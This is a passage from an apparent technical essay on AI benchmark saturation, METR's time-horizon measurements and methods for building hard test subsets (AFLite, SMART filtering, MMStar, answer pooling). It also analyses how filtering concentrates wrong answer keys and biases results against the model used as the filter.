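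The conclusion about Math-500 holds even without the discount. Its R is then 1.4, below the 1.96 needed to distinguish two scores by the usual 95% standard, so the one-point gap between its first and fifth models could still be chance. An R below 1.96 corresponds to an index above about 0.02. Labelling an index of 0.14 "low" is therefore misleading, since a benchmark can have low saturation on this scale and still fail to separate its top five models.

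The index also tests only the first of the two conditions. Akhtar and colleagues take the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has one of the highest index values in the table although its top models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation. Item response theory predicts such cases, because scores bunch together both when the remaining items are too hard for every model and when they are too easy.

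When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of age is modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant by itself. More questions do help to separate models, but part of the effect of size is built into the index, because more questions make SE smaller and R larger even if the scores stay the same.

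Keeping the test questions private had no detectable effect, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the analysis could have missed a large benefit. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone, which is still sensible advice. They had more data on answer formats, with 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks and 31 open-ended ones, and found no meaningful difference between the two groups.

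Akhtar and colleagues do not regard saturation as a fault in itself. If a benchmark is valid, scores that converge near the ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task. The top five models on Math-500 all score above 98%, so the benchmark can no longer rank them, but it can still show that they can solve problems of that standard. Someone who needs only that has no use for a harder test. This reading depends on the scores not being inflated by contamination, which Akhtar and colleagues list as a known problem with Math-500.

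### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure strong models on a scale of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results.

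METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope of the curve. This is the formula from item response theory with different letters, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out. The logarithm of the task's length serves as its difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability. The attraction is that ability comes out in hours, which mean something to people who have never heard of θ.

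Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but they found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also found that repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding more, because a model's attempts at a task tend to have the same result. If attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs should have had all successes or all failures, but 83% did.

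The suite had too few long tasks, and none took people more than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how this affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra notes that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that more of the very long tasks' lengths are guesses. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

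In an analysis by METR, a few tasks largely determined the estimate for a model near the top of the range. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. A more likely explanation than training is that the estimate depends mostly on the few tasks close to the model's level, as the information formula implies.

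The same analysis shows that easy tasks can still affect the measured ability of a strong model. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the estimated horizon.

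Easy tasks had a large influence on the estimate for a strong model, but they distorted it rather than adding information about long tasks. Of the several remedies METR tried, giving all models the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

Errors in the human times matter too. METR estimates that 80% of the task lengths set by researchers' judgement are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest lengths are probably overestimates, because values with upward errors tend to rank highest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time (how long the best horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon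 by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

### Why an upper bound needs failures

A model that passes every task creates a more basic problem than a wide interval, because its results set no upper limit on its horizon. Suppose there are five independent tasks that take people 16 hours each, β is 1, and a model passes all five. METR's formula (with natural logarithms) reduces to a chance of h/(h + 16) of passing each task, where h is the model's horizon in hours. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would pass all five only 3% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the horizon is longer. But a model with a horizon of 160 hours would pass all five 62% of the time, and one with a horizon of 1,600 hours would do so 95% of the time. The fit keeps improving as the horizon gets longer.

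Perfect scores therefore give a lower bound on ability but no upper bound, and adding more tasks of the same length only raises the lower bound. Opus 4.6 failed some tasks, so its interval does have an upper end. But that end, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on assuming that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested lengths.

A customer choosing a model often needs only a lower bound on its ability, but METR and others use such tests to judge whether a model could do something dangerous without human help. Arguing that a model is safe because it is not capable enough requires evidence of an upper limit on its ability. A test suite in which the model solves nearly every task cannot provide that evidence, even if the suite worked well for earlier models.

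The failures also have to come from a lack of ability. Counting failures caused by faulty tools or by running out of tokens would set the upper bound too low. METR tries to prevent this by first adjusting the software around each model on a separate set of tasks, then checking whether the model had a large enough token budget. The difficulty of the failed tasks matters too. If a model passes every task that takes people up to 16 hours and fails only tasks that would take them a year, its limit could be almost anywhere in between. A tight bound therefore requires tasks matched to the model's ability, including some that it fails just above the level at which it succeeds.

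### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR has since added harder tasks to its tests rather than deleting the easy ones, so the ceiling of 16 hours applied to the old set. It published the update in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week.

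The scale may change as longer tasks are added. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again at greater lengths, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. A doubling of the horizon from one week to two might then reflect a small improvement or a very large one. Longer tasks may also involve different kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. Success at a three-month programming task done alone would therefore be uncertain evidence about a three-month project with colleagues.

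The open-ended tasks challenge the idea of a single scale more directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These failures do not seem comparable to those on the longest programming tasks, since scoring an argument can take a person far less than a week. They suggest that models are much weaker at judgement than at work that a program can check.

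If that is right, no single θ describes such a model, and an instance that is far too easy for one of its abilities can be well matched to another. Short tasks that need judgement may be among the most informative for a model with a time horizon of a week. A hard subset that kept only the tasks that take people longest would leave out these short tasks.

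## How hard subsets are built

The simplest way to build a hard subset is to choose a rule and drop every instance it solves. EHOP-HARD uses one greedy rule per problem, and the hard part of SNLI uses a classifier given only the hypothesis. Anyone can repeat such a filter, and readers know exactly which strategy fails on the subset. However, filtering can require many instances. The greedy colouring rule fails on about 2% of random graphs, so finding 100 hard ones means generating about 5,000.

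Designers can't do that with questions people wrote by hand, and they often don't know which shortcuts those questions contain. Most of them therefore remove the questions that models already answer correctly.

### Selecting whole tasks

Designers can build a hard subset of a multi-task benchmark by keeping or dropping whole tasks. BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, consists of 23 tasks from the much larger BIG-Bench collection on which the language models of the time had scored below the average human rater. It became a standard test of general reasoning, but by early 2025 the best models scored above 90%, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025).

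A task selected because models do badly on it overall still contains all its easy instances. Kazemi and colleagues note that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another 5 have at most five options, so guessing alone scores well. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer was a triangle whenever there were three line commands. A task can evidently qualify as hard even though a crude rule solves part of it, as long as models at the time have not learned the rule.

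BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with harder ones that test similar skills. The researchers tried each new task on two versions of Google's Gemini, one of them a reasoning model, and kept making it harder until both scored below 70%. In one of the old tasks, models had to find the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". The researchers first tried making the expressions longer, but the model still scored well because it wrote each one as a line of Python and evaluated it directly. They then replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which ruled out the Python method. They point out that if the model had not used code, they might have stopped at the longer expressions and published a task that is easy for any model that uses code.

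In the original tests, o3-mini got 54.2% of the questions right and the best model without long reasoning got 23.9%. The headline scores are lower, at 44.8% and 9.8%, because they are harmonic means of the task scores, and a few very low scores pull a harmonic mean down sharply. If the 90% on BIG-Bench Hard is an ordinary average, comparing it with the 9.8% would exaggerate how much harder the new tasks are.

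### Filtering question by question

A finer method is to give every question to a group of filter models and count it as easy if enough of them answer correctly. *LIME* (2024), a benchmark of questions about images, drops questions that at least six of ten models answer correctly. It also checks the questions that no model answers correctly, first with GPT-4V and then by hand, because some of them are faulty.

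*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter condition, counting a question as easy only if all seven filter models answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence. SMART keeps a random 10% of the easy questions. It also removes half of each cluster of very similar questions, along with any question that all seven models answer confidently from the options alone. The paper treats questions answered from the options alone as leaked, although a model may also get them right because it knows the subject, as with the question about trees. These questions made up at most 4.4% of any dataset.

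| Dataset | Questions before | Questions after | Share counted as easy | Qwen2-72B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 64.4% | 93.9 → 83.0 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 35.0% | 84.1 → 74.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 27.6% | 88.5 → 84.5 |

The ranking of 29 models hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.95 between the full and filtered versions of each dataset. Gupta and colleagues count this as a success because the smaller sets are cheaper to run, but such a stable ranking is nearly inevitable. If one model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and another gets 930, removing 800 questions that both answer correctly leaves them with scores of 75% and 65%. The gap grows from 2 percentage points to 10, but it is still 20 questions, and a question-by-question comparison gives exactly as much evidence as before that the first model is better.

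A more demanding test is whether filtered scores agree better with human preferences. Filtering ARC raised the correlation between models' scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, from 0.783 to 0.845. Removing the same number of questions at random gave a correlation of 0.774. On the other two datasets, filtering changed the correlation by about 0.01.

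The filter also changed the mix of subjects in MMLU. It removed 73% of the questions on high-school government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra, so the filtered score depends more on algebra than the original did. In ARC, 55% of the questions in the "Challenge" part, which is meant to be harder, were easy for all seven models.

In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used eight small models to filter MMLU, dropping the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models got right. Few of these removals were due to luck, because if all eight models guessed independently among four options, more than four would be right less than 3% of the time.

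GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from about 1 point to 9. The drop in scores doesn't measure the effect of filtering alone, because Wang and colleagues also added questions from other sources, increased the number of answer options, and had experts correct or remove faulty questions.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, by testing each proposed question on several frontier models before it could be submitted. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The researchers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the question writers improve these questions and then chose the final set.

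Question writers who see the models' answers can revise their questions in response, which is impossible when filtering a finished benchmark. Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to change a question, for instance by adding options, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Prizes of up to $5,000 per question also gave writers a reason to keep revising until the models failed. This process rewards anything that makes those models fail, including obscurity and confusing wording as well as depth, and expert review is the only safeguard.

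The first published scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design", but also interpret them as a sign of a large gap between models and experts. Any model used in the screening was almost guaranteed to score near zero, so its low score is weak evidence of that gap. Phan and colleagues attribute the few points that models earned to noise. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly will usually fail it in the screening and sometimes get it right in the real test.

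### AFLite

Filter models that have never trained on a dataset may miss cues peculiar to it, such as the habits of its crowd workers. AFLite finds these cues by training classifiers on the dataset itself. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the method to build its common-sense questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

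1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining instance into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. Split the remaining instances at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings in one part and use it to predict the labels in the other.
3. Repeat step 2 with many random splits. Each instance's predictability score is the share of right predictions among those made while it was outside the training part.
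4. Remove the instances with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a set threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 with the instances that are left. Stop when too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Suppose an instance is held out of training in 50 splits and the classifiers predict its label correctly in 48 of them. Its score is 0.96, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for removal. Predictions from splits where the instance was used for training don't count, because a classifier may have memorised its label.

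The procedure runs in rounds because each removal changes which cues still predict the labels. On SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that used a single model and removed the same number of instances in one pass. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 72.1% on the instances left by the simpler version and 62.6% on those left by the full procedure.

RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original SNLI, so AFLite lowered its score by 30 points. AFLite also cut the training data from 550,000 instances to 92,000, which alone could have lowered the score. To check, the researchers trained RoBERTa on 92,000 randomly chosen instances, and it scored 88.3%. The smaller training set therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 30 points.

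Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite's classifiers use the whole instance, so an instance can be predictable because it contains a giveaway word or because its answer is obvious to any reader. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples along with those that contain shortcuts. The filtered set may also be unfair to the model that supplied the embeddings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises this concern in its title.

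### Removing questions that don't need the image

A more targeted filter withholds part of the input. In a benchmark of questions about images, a question that a text-only model can answer may not test whether a model can use the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives two examples from existing benchmarks: "What is the capital of Nebraska?" and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, at least six of eight text-only models answered correctly.

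The same paper used those eight models to build a benchmark, MMStar, from six existing ones. A question stayed in only if at most two of the eight could answer it without the image, which reduced the pool from 22,401 to 11,607. Three experts then picked 1,500 questions, checking that each one needed the image and balancing the set across six abilities.

This threshold also removes good questions. If eight models guess independently on a four-option question, three or more will be right about 32% of the time, so the filter could drop nearly a third of the questions that need the image. It dropped 48% of the whole pool. Lucky guesses may explain a good part of that figure, although models that declined to answer would have made them rarer. The loss does little harm here, because lucky guesses remove questions at random and plenty remained.

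Answering MMStar's questions seems to require the images. The best of 22 text-only models scored 26.4%, compared with 24.6% for guessing. Several of the 22 were bound to do badly because they had served as filter models, but most had not.

MMMU-Pro, a harder version of a college-level benchmark called MMMU, also removes questions that text-only models can answer, then raises the number of options to ten. Even after this filtering, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* that nine more recent vision models scored between 22% and 33% without the images, where guessing would score 10%. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 33% without the images and 51% with them.

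### The Test-set Stress-Test

A text-only model's score shows which questions it can already answer without the image, but not which ones it could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this before release with a Test-set Stress-Test. The designer randomly divides the test questions into five parts, trains a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scores it on the fifth. Repeating this so that each part is held out once gives every question a score from a model that did not train on it. The average score estimates how much of the benchmark a model can learn to solve without the images, and the individual scores help identify those questions.

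Brown and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen2-7B, a small language model, before and after this training. The scores combine the probability the model gave to the right option and, for numerical questions, how close its answer was to the correct one.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (spatial questions about images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
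| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Both benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates, and their answers follow obvious patterns. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 CV-Bench depth questions that mention them. Without training, the model did about equally badly on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two would have looked equally sound in an ordinary test without images.

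GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, yet training on the other questions did not help Qwen2-7B at all. Models presumably use general knowledge to answer MMMU questions without the image.

Such patterns matter even if no developer trains on the test set, because training data from the same templates contains them too. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding did not depend on seeing the video.

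To repair VSI-Bench, the researchers wrote a filter by hand for each type of question. The filters use only statistics about the answers. For example, nearly all dishwashers are about the same size, so a question about a dishwasher's size is a candidate for removal. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The researchers also tested an automated version that, like AFLite, works in rounds, removing the questions with the highest scores and then retraining. The table gives results for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B.

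| Version of VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,130 questions | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After the hand-written filters | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| After automated removal of 54% | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| After random removal of 54% | – | – | 12.2 to 12.4 |

Judging by these figures, the model scored about 64 with the video and 56 without it on the questions that the hand-written filters removed. The video therefore still added about 9 points on those questions, so the filters removed some evidence of visual ability along with the shortcuts. They also left some shortcuts in, since training with the templates still raised the score without video by 11.7 points on the filtered set.

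### Why random removal is the right comparison

The last row of the table is a control in which the same number of questions was removed at random. Any smaller set of questions will give somewhat different scores, so it's impossible to tell from the filtered set alone whether the change came from which questions were removed or from how many. Randomly removing 54% of VSI-Bench left the gap at an average of 12.4 over ten tries, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a rise to 16.7 is far outside that range.

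The random-removal control keeps the mix of question types roughly constant, but the hand-written filters changed it. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2% of the easy ones, so a wider gap could partly reflect the new mix. One automated run avoided this problem by removing the same fraction of every type, and its gap of 14.1 was still wider than the 12.2 after random removal.

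The gap also widened much less for most other models. Of the seven models Brown and colleagues tested, it widened by more than 4 points only for the trained LLaVA-Video-7B and for Cambrian-S, which was built for spatial reasoning. These two started with the highest scores without video. This is expected, since a filter against learnable patterns should matter most to models that have learned them.

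Brown and colleagues removed the 100 MMMU questions on which training had helped the text-only model most. The gap for another vision model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5. This modest improvement was within the range of 4.6 to 8.75 seen in 1,000 random removals of the same size. They conclude that filtering MMMU behaves like random removal, which fits their finding that the benchmark has few learnable patterns.

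This null result is weak evidence, however. MMMU's validation set has 900 questions. If the images had made no difference on the 100 removed questions, the gap on the other 800 would be 6.7 × 900/800, or about 7.5, which is what the researchers found. An increase that small could easily be due to chance, so even a filter that removed only questions whose images were useless to the model would probably have failed this test. Brown and colleagues also call the control weak, but because the same model's gap did not widen on the filtered VSI-Bench either.

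Which questions are removed also depends heavily on the tool that picks them. Alongside the language model, Brown and colleagues tried a simpler classifier that used hand-made features such as an object's typical size. When the language model picked 200 VSI-Bench questions for removal and the classifier picked 1,000, only 68 were on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 39.

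### Generating new instances or reworking old ones

Filtering can only select from existing questions. For puzzles with a known structure, designers can instead generate instances at the difficulty they want, as Rameshkumar and colleagues did by setting the lookahead of their graphs. They can generate as many hard instances as they need, along with easier ones of the same form for comparison. But the setting they vary must affect how hard the problem is for the solver. For example, longer logical expressions were no harder for a model that evaluated them with Python. Generated questions can also contain more patterns than handwritten ones, as the results for VSI-Bench and CV-Bench show.

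Eltahir and colleagues propose reworking existing multiple-choice questions without removing any or writing new ones. Their method, answer pooling, combines the options from several questions about the same text, image or topic into one list. The model must match each question to its answer, using each option at most once. Suppose three questions about a story ask who wrote a letter, who hid it and who found it, each with four names as options. A model can normally get a question right by ruling out three names, but with pooling it has up to 12 names to consider, including the right answers to the other two questions.

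Pooling also makes guessing nearly useless. With five four-option questions, a guesser has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting all five right in the usual format. The pooled format has 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 possible assignments, so the chance is about one in 1.9 million.

All 18 models in the study lost accuracy when the researchers pooled the options. On questions about long passages, the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. To test whether the longer, more awkward prompt caused part of the loss, the researchers kept the format and the number of options but replaced the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions. On the same passages, every text model then scored at least as well as it had in the ordinary multiple-choice format, so the prompt did not cause the loss.

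Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit", the points that the usual format gives for ruling out options. A model can earn some of those points through partial knowledge of the passage or subject, so the pooled score is simply a stricter measure of whether a model can recognise the answer.

They also argue that designers can keep raising the difficulty by pooling more questions at a time. When they went from three questions per group to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 35% to 9%. Most of that fall came from requiring more correct answers per group, since a model that got single questions right 70% of the time would get all six right only about 12% of the time. Each question became only slightly harder, with Qwen3-32B's accuracy on single questions falling from 70% to 64%.

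Pooling requires questions that share a context, and no option may be a correct answer to more than one of them. A check by three language models flagged 7.5% of the passage questions as possibly breaking the second condition. Pooling also helps least with strong models, which most need a harder test. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only about 1 point on MMLU-Pro, so the method is more useful for correcting weak models' scores than for finding strong models' limits.

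## What filtering does to the score that remains

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 instances, 30 of them with wrong answer keys, and a model answers 92% of the other 970 correctly. On the 30, it gives the true answer and the grader marks it wrong. The model then fails all 30 and about 78 of the others. A designer who keeps only the instances the model failed gets a hard subset of about 108, and 28% of them have wrong answer keys. A perfect solver would score 97% on the full benchmark and 72% on the hard subset.

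If w is the share of wrong keys in the full benchmark and a is the filter model's accuracy on the sound instances, the share of wrong keys in the subset is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

A better filter model leaves a subset with a larger share of wrong keys. A model that gets 98% of the sound instances right fails only about 19 of them, so 61% of its failures have wrong keys. The formula assumes that the model never matches a wrong key. It sometimes will, by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's writer, so the real share should be somewhat lower.

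### Wrong keys among the failures

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to the newer of two relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels on its 50,000 validation images are wrong. Among the images that one older classifier got wrong, 28% had wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main experiment got wrong, 61% did, excluding a few on which the annotators were unsure. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

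Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were what a designer would want: correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier recognised anything that was there. Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in the given label, a common way to look for labelling mistakes. In a set of the same size taken from the low-confidence end of that ranking, 58% of the labels were wrong. Building a hard subset is nearly the same procedure as searching for label errors, except that the images found are kept instead of discarded.

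Filtering for hard examples doesn't have to raise the share of wrong labels. To build the hard test set ImageNet-A, researchers filtered web images against a classifier, then had people pick out the clear pictures of single objects. Based on one annotator's labels for a sample, 10% of the set's labels are wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. The human selection is probably the reason, since a version of the same filter without that step raised the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 24.1% on ImageNet's own images.

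For current language models, the best evidence comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. They used 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 of them on every attempt. The physicists found a faulty question or reference answer in 86 of the 98 and a grading mistake in 4. The model was wrong on the other 8. In a hard subset made of those 98 questions, 88% would have been faulty, compared with at least 43% of the full set.

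Removing the 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, so the rise proves little unless the physicists judged the questions correctly. They looked only at failures here, so they could not find wrong answer keys that the model had matched.

The results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter theory, avoid both problems. The physicists checked every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs may have made a question slightly easier by spelling out an assumption, but any solver would have needed most of them. For example, one question from another of the benchmarks required an energy but didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

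### The audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Very hard questions are also hard to check, so a benchmark can have many wrong answer keys even without filtering. FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after human review, and in June Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the audit had addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

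Every model scored higher on the new version, and the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier. If every error in the old version made the grader reject a correct answer, even a perfect solver could have scored only 58% on it.

Rankings should stay stable when no model gets credit on problems with wrong keys. Two models that solve 80% and 60% of the sound problems would score about 46% and 35% on a benchmark where 42% of the keys are wrong, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. But the order is not guaranteed, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which label errors could lead people to choose the weaker model.

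SWE-bench Verified is a clearer case of wrong keys being concentrated among failures. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The share in the full benchmark is probably not much higher, because tests that reject correct code can hardly have been common among the problems o3 solved consistently. Selecting for o3's failures therefore raised the share of flawed problems from roughly 16% to 59%.

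In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description left out. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and that evidently came from the software's release notes. Filtering can therefore make leakage matter more. Once the fair problems are gone, much of the remaining score may depend on memorized details that nobody could work out. OpenAI gave up the benchmark for a similar reason.

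OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. It later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Yet the best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones. Part of the explanation is that some tests are too lax and let an incomplete fix pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often chose this as the main fault. A filter that keeps the tasks models fail would tend to drop those with lax tests and keep those with overly strict ones, so nearly all the remaining errors would lower scores.

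### Bias against the filter model

Even with a perfect answer key, a hard subset built from one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 instances. Both fail on 100, and each fails on another 100 that the other solves. If the designer keeps only the 200 instances that A failed, A scores 0% on them and B scores 50%. Filtering with B instead would reverse the result, so the choice of filter alone decides which of two equally good models appears better.

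The most thorough study of this bias is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Phang and three co-authors filtered four datasets with AFLite, which repeatedly removes instances whose labels simple classifiers can predict. They used each of 18 language models both as the source of the filter and as a model to test, training separate copies for the two roles.

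Filtering with a stronger model generally left harder instances. On MultiNLI, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. Nearly all the models then scored within ten points of each other, so small differences in the number of right answers could move a model several places, and the rankings changed from one filter to the next. On the two common-sense datasets, the stronger models still tended to score higher, though again not in a consistent order.

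Almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter came from the same pretrained model, and none rose. The same thing can happen when people write questions to defeat a model. On two rounds of a dataset written to defeat RoBERTa-Large, that model scored clearly below chance, while most others scored at about chance.

The filtered sets also had too many instances on which people disagreed. Five annotators had labelled each sentence pair, and a pair entered the original dataset if at least three chose the same label. Stronger filter models left pairs with lower average agreement. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. But when annotators split three to two, it is hard to defend marking the minority answer as plainly wrong.

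These models had all been trained on the datasets in question, so the effects may differ in size for today's language models. The arithmetic of A and B still applies to any benchmark that removes the items a particular model can already solve.

### Failures by chance

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Some of the instances that a model fails on one attempt are therefore ones it usually solves, and it will solve many of these when it tries again. This is an example of regression to the mean. A group chosen for extreme results on one measurement tends to be less extreme on the next, because the first results were partly due to luck.

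You cannot tell from a single score how much luck was involved. A model that scores 80% may have an 80% chance of solving each instance, or it may always solve four fifths of them and never solve the rest. If a benchmark designer keeps only the instances the model failed and runs it on them again, the first kind of model will score about 80% and the second will score zero.

Results from Ansari and colleagues make it possible to estimate the effect for a current model. GPT-5.6 Sol made four attempts at each of the 116 Humanity's Last Exam questions that passed the audit, and failed 99 of the 464 attempts. Of those failures, 40 were on the 10 questions it never solved, and 27 were on the 9 questions it solved once. The other 32 were on questions it solved two or three times.

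Suppose a designer had kept only the questions that the model failed on one particular attempt. On another attempt, the model would have solved a third of the kept questions in the second group, because one of the three remaining attempts at each succeeded. It would have solved between two thirds and all of those in the third group. Averaged over all pairs of attempts, its score on the hard subset would have been between 31% and 41%. If someone released the same model under a new name, it would appear to have improved greatly on questions that its predecessor could not answer.

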